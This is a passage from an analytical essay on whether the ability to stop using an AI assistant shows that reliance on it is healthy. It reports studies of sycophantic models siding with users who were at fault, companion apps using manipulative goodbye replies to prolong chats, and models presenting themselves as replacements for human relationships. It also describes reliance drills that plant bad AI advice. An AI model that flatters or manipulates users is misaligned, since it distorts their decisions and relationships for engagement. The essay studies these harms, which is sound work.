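Comparing people with how they would be if they had never used AI can also be too lenient. Suppose a bookkeeper uses AI, and competition from other AI users has cut what she could earn without it from $800 a week to $500. She would earn $500 whether she stopped now or had never started, so she passes the test.

The revision also doesn't account for how the provider and the user share the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a store owner who raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A buyer who badly needs the shovel is better off buying it than going without, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price. A provider could likewise raise its subscription price until it took nearly all the benefit of the assistant, and its users would still pass the revised test.

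#### Other protections in place of exit

Some protections limit the supplier's discretion instead of giving the user an alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor offers to perform a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee. The patient has no real choice, but the doctor doesn't exploit her, because the terms are fair.

For assistants, such protections could include guaranteed continuity of service, as Great Britain's energy customers have, and a say in changes to it. They could also include accountability to a court or regulator that could overrule the provider and make it pay for harm.

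Jang and colleagues argue that a chance to speak isn't enough for effective voice, because the group and the platform also have to uphold the speaker's terms. In one project they discuss, people who stutter helped design video meeting features, including a signal that the speaker hasn't finished and a pause before fluent speakers can rejoin. By their standard, a feedback form gives an assistant's users very little voice.

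This revision works for the hardest cases, such as a drug that only one company makes, but it requires people to trust whoever provides the protection. Jang and colleagues cite research in which disabled people went without devices they needed because their insurance was inflexible. In another study they cite, support for disabled people risked collapsing when the one person championing it left the institution. Users of AI assistants have even less protection. GPT-4o's users, for example, got two weeks' notice of its retirement.

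Protections don't restore lost skills either. The bookkeeper could have completely secure access to an assistant and still be unable to work out for herself what she wanted to say to her sister. The most defensible requirement is therefore that people be able to judge what they value without an assistant and, for other tasks, have either a provider they can leave or protections that are about as good.

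### Endorsement on reflection

Anthropic has adopted a different criterion for its assistant, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

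This criterion gives sensible answers in cases where the exit test doesn't. A person with diabetes would endorse taking insulin, few readers would choose to give up reading, and the blind man would presumably keep his assistant.

But an assistant may influence the reflection people use to judge it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, observes that people who think things through with an AI can feel free of social pressure even as the AI "constrains and redirects the conditions under which autonomous reflection occurs". *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to make decisions and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the feeling of being free. One concern in the research it reviews is that AI systems manipulate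 this feeling. The bookkeeper could ask her assistant whether she relies on it too much, find the answer reassuring, and sincerely endorse her reliance.

A lack of alternatives can also lead people to endorse their reliance on AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A man with nobody else to talk to may wholeheartedly endorse spending every evening with an AI companion.

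"Would endorse" also refers to reflection that may never happen, so someone has to guess the result. During a conversation, the assistant makes this guess, and the company that runs it may profit from the reliance. The answer could also depend on what we assume the person knows. The bookkeeper might endorse her reliance until she learned how often the tax answers were wrong. Even well-informed endorsement doesn't reduce the provider's power, since people can sincerely approve of a king who treats them well while he still rules them.

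For information and advice, Askell and colleagues add the condition that the source must be reliable and people's trust must be sensitive to how reliable it is. Under this condition, people can reasonably rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything. If the assistant's tax answers got worse after an update, the bookkeeper should come to trust them less. Being able to stop doesn't ensure this, because someone who could easily leave may never notice a reason to. To help meet this condition, the blind man could occasionally ask a volunteer to read a medicine label a second time.

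### Dependence as a normal condition

Some philosophers would question the exit test's assumption that a healthy adult could manage alone. Kittay (2020), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, describes people without disabilities as only "temporarily abled", since everyone goes through periods of dependence. She regards assistance as a resource, not a limitation. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people need the virtues of acknowledged dependence as well as those of independence. *Understanding Dependency in the Work of Eva Feder Kittay and Alasdair MacIntyre* finds that the two recommend different responses to dependence, because Kittay is a liberal influenced by the ethics of care and MacIntyre follows Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

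Kittay explains that disability activists in the 1960s and 1970s stopped defining independence as self-sufficiency, or doing everything oneself, and defined it as self-determination, or deciding how to live with whatever help one needs. The sociologist Irving Zola, who was disabled, recalled how important it had been to him to get places "under my own steam". He later concluded that he had lost much of his social and psychological independence by doing so.

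Kittay also discusses the psychologist Margret Baltes's research on frail old people in supported housing. Some of them accepted help with tasks they could have done themselves, but only with great effort, and saved their energy for things they found more satisfying. Kittay calls this managed dependence. The bookkeeper may be doing something similar when she hands over her letters and finishes work early.

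Theories of relational autonomy, which Rogers and colleagues favor, extend this view to the capacity for self-government. They hold that people develop, keep and exercise autonomy only with a great deal of support from others, and that exploitative relationships and unjust institutions can damage it. If they are right, people ordinarily can't manage without support, so being unable to do so can't by itself make reliance unhealthy. It matters more whether the support strengthens or weakens a person's capacity to direct her life.

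The relational view is persuasive about people, but it applies less well to assistants. Kittay's argument is strongest for dependence that nobody can avoid, as in infancy, illness and old age, but the bookkeeper wrote her own letters for years and could have gone on doing so. Kittay also says each person's value comes from "the chain of dependent relations" that makes everyone's life possible. A user may someday care for the friend who helps her now, but she gives the provider of her assistant only money and data.

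The fact that dependence is normal also doesn't show which kinds are good. Baltes found that the people around these residents responded to dependent behavior and largely ignored independent behavior. This gave residents a reason to become more dependent than they needed to be, and a company that profits from heavy use of its AI assistant could give its customers a similar reason.

Jang and colleagues distinguish good dependence from bad by asking whether disabled people get to decide how they do something and have that decision respected, rather than whether they can do it alone. They call this relational sovereignty, and it includes the power to choose between independence and interdependence. In the literal sense, the blind man lacks that power, because he can't read a printed letter alone. He has it only in the sense that he can choose among a neighbor, a volunteer and an app, and decide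 what the app may see and store. In that sense, their standard is close to requiring that he be able to change provider and have an effective voice.

### The people with the fewest alternatives

The exit test tends to be hardest on people who have the least. A wealthy executive who uses an AI assistant for every letter passes because he could hire a secretary tomorrow. A cleaner who moved to the country at forty and uses an assistant to write to her landlord fails because she can't afford to hire anybody, even though she uses it far less. Calling his reliance healthy and hers unhealthy seems to insult her for being disadvantaged. Kittay, citing the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon, notes that independence was once the status of elites who could command other people's services. The executive similarly passes because he can pay someone else to write his letters.

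Defenders of the test can reply that a failing result reflects badly on the cleaner's situation, not on her. People call a damp apartment unhealthy without blaming the tenant. If she can't do without the assistant because the city has no free interpreters or advice center, her result is a reason to provide them. Jang and colleagues similarly attribute dependence to the terms that other people impose. They also warn that independence can become abandonment if support lapses and the individual has to carry the whole burden again.

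This reply is logically sound, but a description of someone's circumstances easily becomes a judgment of their character. When the presidential candidate Mitt Romney called 47% of Americans "dependent" in 2012, many people took it as an insult.

Labeling people as vulnerable can also do practical harm. Rogers and colleagues describe how ethics rules for medical research labeled whole groups as vulnerable, which could exclude them from studies and leave doctors knowing less about how to treat them. They also criticize the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which was supposed to protect children. They argue that it treated vulnerability as a lack of competence and created new vulnerabilities.

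Whether the reply is sincere depends on what its defenders would do about a failing result. Paying for an interpreter or guaranteeing that the cleaner can keep a free assistant would address her situation, while taking the assistant away or showing her warnings about overuse would treat her as the problem. Calling reliance like hers "insecure" instead of "unhealthy" would also help, since the result shows only that she would be in trouble if she lost the assistant.

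## Is the ability to stop sufficient?

The executive who uses an assistant for every letter passes the exit test because he could hire a secretary tomorrow, and he would still pass if the letters were full of errors. This is consistent with the test, which states only a necessary condition for healthy reliance. But people who say "I could stop if I wanted to" usually offer it as proof that nothing is wrong. They treat being able to stop and manage without the assistant as sufficient.

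A single case of unhealthy reliance that the person could easily end would refute that claim. To look for one, suppose the bookkeeper has kept up her skills and has copies of all her records. If she stopped using the assistant today, she would reach the floor within a week and lose almost nothing.

### A user with no reason to leave

Whenever a woman asks an AI assistant about the money her sister owes her, it tells her that she is in the right. She believes it and stops returning her sister's calls. She could cancel her subscription tonight, but she sees no reason to, because the advice seems good.

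Researchers call excessive agreement of this kind sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. One of the tests, described in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

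In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and trusted it more. Nothing tied them to the model, but the conversations that made them surer they were right also made them more willing to use it again. Some of them may really have been in the right, and the experiment measured intentions rather than behavior. Still, together with the high approval that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially distorting conversations, these results make a user's satisfaction weak evidence that her reliance is healthy.

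Making it easier to switch wouldn't necessarily help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabeled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. People were free to continue with any of them, and 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. It's reasonable to prefer agreement for a pleasant chat, but someone who wants to know whether she has treated her sister fairly has a reason to choose differently, and she may not realize it.

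### Harm done before leaving

A person may be able to stop using an assistant easily but unable to undo decisions made while relying on it. Suppose a man has a small tumor that surgeons could remove. He dreads the operation, and over two weeks of conversations an assistant encourages him to refuse it. Eight months later, the cancer has spread. He gives up the assistant that afternoon and doesn't miss it, but he can't get the eight months back. Likewise, someone who has resigned from a job can't get it back by giving up the assistant if the employer has since filled it.

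The users whom Sharma and colleagues describe as outsourcing their love lives are in a similar position. They asked Claude for complete scripts for romantic messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and apparently sent them with little or no change. Many could presumably have written their own messages, but that ability could not undo the ones they had already sent.

People seem quite ready to act on an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The team also rated the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming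 the advised actions were. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed the advice.

These participants could hardly have come to rely on the AI in one 20-minute conversation. That makes the result more relevant here, because being free to walk away did not stop them from acting first. The study doesn't show that they were harmed. The model seldom gave harmful advice, and the researchers filtered it out when it did. People also aren't wholly uncritical of AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly. But an assistant can give fluent reasons for a poor recommendation. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant told the companion, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible."

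A defender of the sufficiency claim could rightly object that a bad result doesn't make reliance unhealthy. Patients sometimes die after following excellent medical advice, and that doesn't mean they should have ignored their doctors. So the man with the tumor is a counterexample only if something was wrong with how he relied on the assistant. Suppose he regularly lets it settle decisions he can't reverse and never checks how good its advice is. That habit is dangerous even when nothing goes wrong, like driving without a seat belt, and his ability to stop later doesn't make the decisions he makes now any safer.

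### Goodbyes that prolong the conversation

A person may also be free to leave but meet resistance when she tries. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They first found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app often gets a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

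The team then sent 1,200 farewells, 200 to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

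To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six randomly assigned replies to their goodbye and could click a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
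|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Among a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15,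 so it doesn't seem to need a long attachment.

The last column is partly reassuring. Readers said they would be more likely to quit an app whose companion pleaded or grabbed, so the threat of exit gives companies a reason to avoid crude manipulation. But the most effective reply did not make them more likely to quit. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas suggested that tactics people don't recognize as manipulative may be especially harmful.

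These experiments measured an extra minute or so in a single session, not whether anyone failed to give up an app for good. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users over time, so these tactics clearly don't keep everyone. A person who says goodbye three times a day and stays 82 seconds longer each time would lose about 25 hours a year, but she would probably tire of the tactic long before a year passed. Still, participants could leave at any time using the button in front of them, and the companion influenced them anyway, through curiosity or politeness rather than a more enjoyable conversation.

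General assistants may do some of this too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) lists 37 dark patterns, or designs that steer users in a company's interest, that could apply to either kind of chatbot. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general models against a code that forbids, among other things, hooks that extend a conversation and replies that present the AI as a replacement for human relationships. Violations ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, released 19 months earlier. These rates overstate how often users would see violations, because the team selected messages that had already led older models to break a rule. The totals also don't show how common conversation hooks are. But models presented themselves as replacements for human relationships in 63% of the checks for that behavior, which matters to anyone who would need other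 people to do without an assistant.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation, so romantic messages may prolong conversations, or they may be more common in conversations that would have been long anyway.

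### Small steps toward a large exit cost

A person who can stop today may be losing that ability too slowly to notice. Suppose that it would cost the bookkeeper $700 to give up the assistant and reach her floor, and that the most she can bear is $1,000. Each month she hands over one more small task and forgets a little more of an old one, so the exit cost rises by 5%. After *k* months it is

$700 × 1.05*ᵏ*.

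| Months from now | Exit cost | Result with a $1,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | Passes |
| 7 | $985 | Passes |
| 8 | $1,034 | Fails |
| 12 | $1,257 | Fails |
| 24 | $2,258 | Fails |

After two years, the exit cost is 3.2 times what it was at the start. The first month adds $35 and the last adds about $108, less than 3% of her monthly earnings. She could reverse any one of these increases with a few hours of unaided work, but reversing all 24 would cost her more than $1,500.

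The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer version of this problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may turn it up by one step, too small for him to feel, in exchange for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to the start. The bookkeeper is better off because she can go back, but she too could reach a position she would never have chosen through a series of sensible choices.

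It's fair to object that the exit test does catch her, in month eight. But by then leaving already costs more than she can bear, and she finds out only if she repeats the test and keeps the same ceiling. If she compares each month only with the one before, she may never see a problem. How long a pass remains valid depends on how fast the exit cost is growing. With a cost of *S*, a ceiling of *C* and monthly growth of *g*, it lasts

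ln(*C*/*S*) / ln(1 + *g*)

months. That is a little over seven months at 5% growth and about 18 months at 2%.

The 5% figure is invented, and there is little evidence on how quickly stopping gets harder. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an assistant every other day for three weeks or use none. By the end, those with a sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. They felt increasingly understood by the assistant even though the researchers erased the history after each conversation, so that part of its appeal did not depend on stored context. But the shift in whom they would ask for advice appeared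 early and then held, unlike the steady rise in the table.

Heavier users often report worse outcomes, but they may have been worse off to begin with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment in which the type of chatbot use researchers assigned made no significant difference. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the result doesn't show that the extra use harmed them.

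Sharma and colleagues suggest how small distortions could accumulate even if stopping became no harder. Someone who acts on a false belief changes her circumstances, which then shape her next decision. If the bookkeeper sends her sister a cold message on the assistant's advice, the sister's angry reply makes the next cold message seem justified.

### Counting only an informed ability to stop

A defender can reply that these people could not stop in the sense that matters. A patient has not freely agreed to an operation if the surgeon lied about it, and a person may likewise not be free to stop using an assistant if she has been deceived about her reasons for stopping. On this view, reliance is healthy if the person could stop and manage without the assistant, knows enough to judge whether she should stop, and is not manipulated when she decides.

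This revision handles the counterexamples rather well. The bookkeeper whose assistant always takes her side and the user whose companion uses a hook to keep her from leaving no longer pass. Someone for whom leaving is gradually getting harder fails if she doesn't know it. The man with the tumor fails if the assistant misrepresented the operation or if he didn't know how reliable its advice was. If he understood the risks and refused the operation anyway, the revised claim implies that his reliance was healthy and his decision was his own, which seems right.

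The drawback of the revised claim is that its verdicts no longer depend mostly on the ability to stop. Suppose two bookkeepers have the same skills and records and would find it equally hard to stop using their assistants. One has an accurate assistant that says when it is unsure, and the other has one that flatters. The revised claim distinguishes the two cases only by standards of truthfulness and manipulation, which have to come from elsewhere. An examiner would need to know whether the tax answers are correct, how much a user should understand about the answers' error rate, and where persuasion becomes manipulation.

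People disagree about that last boundary. A fond aunt might say "You're leaving already?" at the door. The researchers who classified farewells agreed almost perfectly once they had settled on categories, which shows that people can apply such a standard consistently, but not that the line is in the right place. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their code reflects choices not everyone shares, and they would let an informed adult override its defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

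The original exit test was attractive because it avoided such questions. An examiner could see whether the bookkeeper managed without the assistant and didn't have to judge its advice. The revised test loses that advantage. The defender can point to medicine, where informed consent also depends on separate standards for what doctors must disclose, and nobody thinks this makes a patient's right to refuse pointless. But hospitals don't treat consent as proof that an operation is safe, and they also check the surgeon's competence.

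Informing users is also harder than it sounds. According to The Decoder, telling participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues that a response came from an AI did not weaken its effect. Many proposed laws would require chatbots to remind people that they are not human, but Michal Luria of CDT told Karpas that nearly all users already know this.

Warnings about manipulation itself work somewhat better. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an assistant whose scripted behavior included flattery and favoritism toward certain brands. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. Those who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations. Those warned by a separate program at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%, although they were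 no better at flagging it. Requiring people to write a response to each warning had no clear benefit. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people, but even with the most effective warning, participants followed more than half of the slanted recommendations.

Recognizing manipulation can help people resist it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the farewell research, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less drawn in by curiosity. But so few people notice that a standard relying on users' awareness would protect hardly anyone. The requirement that a decision be free from manipulation therefore has to apply mainly to the assistant's behavior, which is its provider's responsibility.

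### How long a mistake can last

Although the ability to stop doesn't make reliance healthy, it can limit how long a mistake continues. Let *h* be the harm a mistake does each week, *n* the number of weeks before the person notices it, and *e* the number of weeks she then needs to stop. Let *A* be any harm that happens at once and can't be undone. The total is

*A* + *h* × (*n* + *e*).

An easier exit reduces only *e*. Suppose the assistant's reminders are so curt that the bookkeeper loses $50 of work a week, and a client complains after two weeks. If she then needs 20 weeks to stop relying on the assistant for letters, she loses $1,100 in total. If she needs two weeks, she loses $200, so the easier exit prevents most of the loss.

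Now suppose the mistake is a wrong deduction that also costs her $50 a week, but she learns of it only from an audit after 100 weeks. She loses $6,000 in total with the slow exit and $5,100 with the fast one. The fast exit still saves her $900, but that is now only 15% of the loss. She would save far more if a colleague checked a few returns each quarter and caught the error early. Other users who notice the mistake and leave don't help her notice it, but if they had complained, the provider might have corrected it.

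The formula also assumes that the harm ends when the reliance does, but harm from a false belief can continue. If the bookkeeper stops using the assistant because of a price increase but still thinks the deduction is legal, she will keep claiming it in returns she prepares herself. Where nearly all the harm is in *A*, as it was for the man who refused his operation, a second opinion beforehand would protect the person far better than an easy exit afterwards.

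## How an exit test can be carried out

The bookkeeper's recovery from 60% to 100% of her output is an invented example. To find out how she would do, someone has to take the assistant away for a while and compare her work with and without it.

### A trial for one person and one job

Such a trial has seven steps:

1. Choose a single job, such as letters to clients.
2. Write down the floor, the time limit and the cost ceiling before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.
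3. Choose which exit to test. To test going without, block every assistant. To test changing provider, block only the present one.
4. Decide how much warning to give.
5. Record a few ordinary weeks with the assistant.
6. Withdraw it, and keep a weekly record of results, hours worked, money lost, distress and jobs put off.
7. Restore it, record a few more weeks, and compare.

Measuring output again after the assistant returns helps correct for changes unrelated to the assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper sends 20 correct letters a week before the trial, 14 during it and 18 afterwards. Her output during the trial is 70% of what it was before. But the drop from 20 to 18 suggests that business was slowing anyway, and her output during the trial is about 74% of the average of the before and after counts. If she saved difficult letters until the assistant came back, the later count would be too high,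 so postponed jobs need to be counted separately.

Withdrawing the assistant without warning tests whether a user is ready for an outage, but if she knows the date months ahead, she can finish her pending work first. As a compromise, she could agree to a trial some time in the spring and let a colleague pick the week.

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* takes participants through four phases over about two weeks: normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. Participants answer a few questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times to do thinking tasks while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The block they can bypass is a useful refinement because it helps to distinguish people who are reluctant to work without the assistant from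 people who are unable to. Someone who keeps bypassing it but copes well under the full block can do the work unaided and has trouble resisting the assistant. But people usually get better at laboratory tasks with practice, which could make the later phases look easier than they were.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with a simpler design, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Participants completed five surveys and short daily questionnaires during the study, and 442 of them answered another survey two weeks later.

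The people who abstained for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference persisted at the later survey. They also met more people in person. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an assistant. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people no longer have human alternatives, and it is a reason to record what people gain from stopping as well as what they lose.

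The trial is less informative about how well people cope at work, although 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Time spent working didn't differ significantly between the groups, but someone who took twice as long over each letter and sent half as many would work the same hours, so an exit test of the bookkeeper would have to count the letters sent.

### Where trials go wrong

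A trial that is too short can produce a false failure or a false pass. In the invented figures, the bookkeeper would fail a one-week trial with an 80% floor, though she reaches that floor in week three. A trial shorter than the time limit can show that she fails only if her losses have already passed the ceiling. A good first week may not last either, as Italy's ban suggested. Some effects also take time to appear. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap in daily social contact between their two groups widened over the fortnight, and that those who had abstained longer felt more competent and autonomous only at the later survey. By contrast, Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* reports that when the software company had about 120 people work one day with AI and one day without, collaboration looked the same on both days.

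Researchers can reduce, but not remove, participants' temptation to wait for the assistant's return. They could choose tasks that can't be postponed, or tell participants only the minimum length of the trial. A participant who is told "at least four weeks" has more reason to adapt than one who knows the end date.

Being observed changes behavior too. Participants who guess that the researchers expect them to flourish without AI may report that they are flourishing. Zhao and colleagues had their control group abstain for a day, partly to reduce this effect by giving everyone some experience of stopping. Self-reports can also be checked against records of actual use. Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data, the difference in use was not significant.

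Some participants will use AI when they are supposed to work without it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes asking people to work in full-screen mode and preventing the group that wrote stories without AI from pasting text. The researchers excluded 35 online workers from one of the two studies, but they acknowledge that a careful participant could still have used another device. A bookkeeper running a trial for her own benefit could likewise use her phone, so it may be better to let her record slips than to assume there won't be any.

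The hardest problem is recruiting the right people. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which excluded those who would have needed more, the people it is most important to include in an exit test. Developers in METR's study avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more developers would then refuse to take part.

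People who drop out can also distort the result. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, more people seem to have dropped out of the group that never had AI. If the weaker ones left, the group that had AI would have looked worse by comparison. The team addressed this in a second experiment. In an exit test, those who drop out may be the ones who can't manage without AI, so an examiner should count them and ask why they left.

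### When withdrawing the assistant is dangerous

The trial itself could seriously harm some people. A man who uses an assistant to read medicine labels could take the wrong dose without it, and someone who turns to a chatbot at night when she feels suicidal could lose the only support she uses. The Calgary study excludes people with severe, unmanaged mental health conditions that could make taking part risky. Oh and colleagues excluded dependence on AI as a relationship from their Korean study. These are sensible precautions, but they mean a reassuring average from such studies doesn't apply to the people most at risk.

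Nobody should test these people by switching the assistant off. An examiner can ask them who else they would call and check that this person or service answers. If someone wants to cut down on using the assistant, other support should be in place first, and a clinician can help them do it gradually. The man with the medicine labels can work with a sighted volunteer while the assistant stays available, which tests the alternative before he has to depend on it.

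Even a low-risk trial needs a stopping rule that is agreed in advance. For the bookkeeper, a missed filing deadline or several nights without sleep might end it. If a trial ends early for safety, that result should be recorded along with the reason, because a trial that stops over one missed deadline does not show that she could never manage.

### What banks do instead

Banks can't stop serving customers for a month as a test, so the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act relies heavily on the tested exit plans it requires for important outside computing services. Contracts for these services must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. A supplementary European Union regulation requires each such contract to have a documented exit plan that accounts for long, unforeseen interruptions, poor or failed service, and an unexpected end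 to the contract.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has published advice on what a plan for cloud services should contain. The ECB's *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025) recommends, at a minimum:

- the critical milestones of the exit;
- the tasks involved and the skills they require;
- a rough estimate of the time and cost.

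A bank that plans to move to another supplier should keep an up-to-date list of qualified ones. Experts first review the exit plan on paper, including how much data would have to move. Staff then walk through their tasks to make sure they can do them, and the bank periodically tests the most critical steps. Someone who didn't write the plan should verify that it is feasible.

This approach takes far less effort than a full withdrawal and would suit many users. The bookkeeper's plan might fit on one page, with the name of a second assistant, the location of her exported records, and the phone number of a colleague who has agreed to help.

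An exit plan doesn't create alternatives where none exist, however. The ECB has reported that 82% of the critical functions that large banks outsource to external providers are difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Of those, 95% are also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78% of all the critical functions outsourced to external providers have no easy exit of either kind.

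### Tests that leave the assistant running

Two other tools measure reliance without taking the assistant away. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose the reliance drill, which resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An investigator secretly makes the assistant give bad advice, either by editing its answers or by instructing it to mislead. In one demonstration, such an instruction led GPT-4o mini to name the wrong heart condition for a patient's symptoms. Users who reject the advice pass, and the investigator flags the others as possibly over-reliant.

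A drill can cause harm, so the investigator first weighs realism against risk. Hunter and colleagues suggest, for example, blocking outgoing mail during a drill for doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. They think drills in nuclear command should take place only in a dedicated training environment. They also warn that staff may grow anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to assistants that nobody monitors.

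Drills measure whether people notice mistakes, which is a different ability from managing without the assistant. An editor who catches every error in someone else's draft may be unable to write her own by the deadline. The two tests complement each other, though. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. By that definition, if the bookkeeper accepts a planted error about depreciation, she has over-relied only if she would have got the answer right herself, and a period without the assistant is the most direct way to find out.

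The Offloading Score estimates how much of a task a person hands over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, record a user's keystrokes, clicks and screen and divide the work into *n* steps. A language model then replaces each step done with AI by the steps an average person would need without it, which gives a longer workflow of *m* steps. The score is

(*m* − *n*) / *m*.

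If the bookkeeper completes a reminder in six steps with the assistant and would need ten without it, her score is 0.4, meaning that the assistant saves 40% of the steps.

To validate the score, the team had 40 freelance developers build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, and the one-hour group had a higher average score, at 0.451 against 0.308. Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

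The score can't replace an exit test because it is based on an imagined average person, so a developer who could write the code herself and one who couldn't would get the same score for the same workflow. Developers with higher scores tended to understand their finished programs less well, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 only when the team left out the 30% of participants who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their programs. Five of the 11 people in that group said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. They may have learned something, but the score doesn't show whether they could now build those features alone.

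| Tool | Withdraws the assistant? | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal trial | Yes | Results, costs and distress without it | Whether a permanent exit would go the same way |
| Exit plan | No, though staff rehearse critical steps | Whether there is a workable way out | How well people would perform afterwards |
| Reliance drill | No; an investigator plants errors | Whether people notice bad advice | Whether they could do the job alone |
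| Offloading Score | No | The share of steps the tool saves | Whether this user could do those steps |

### Who should run the test

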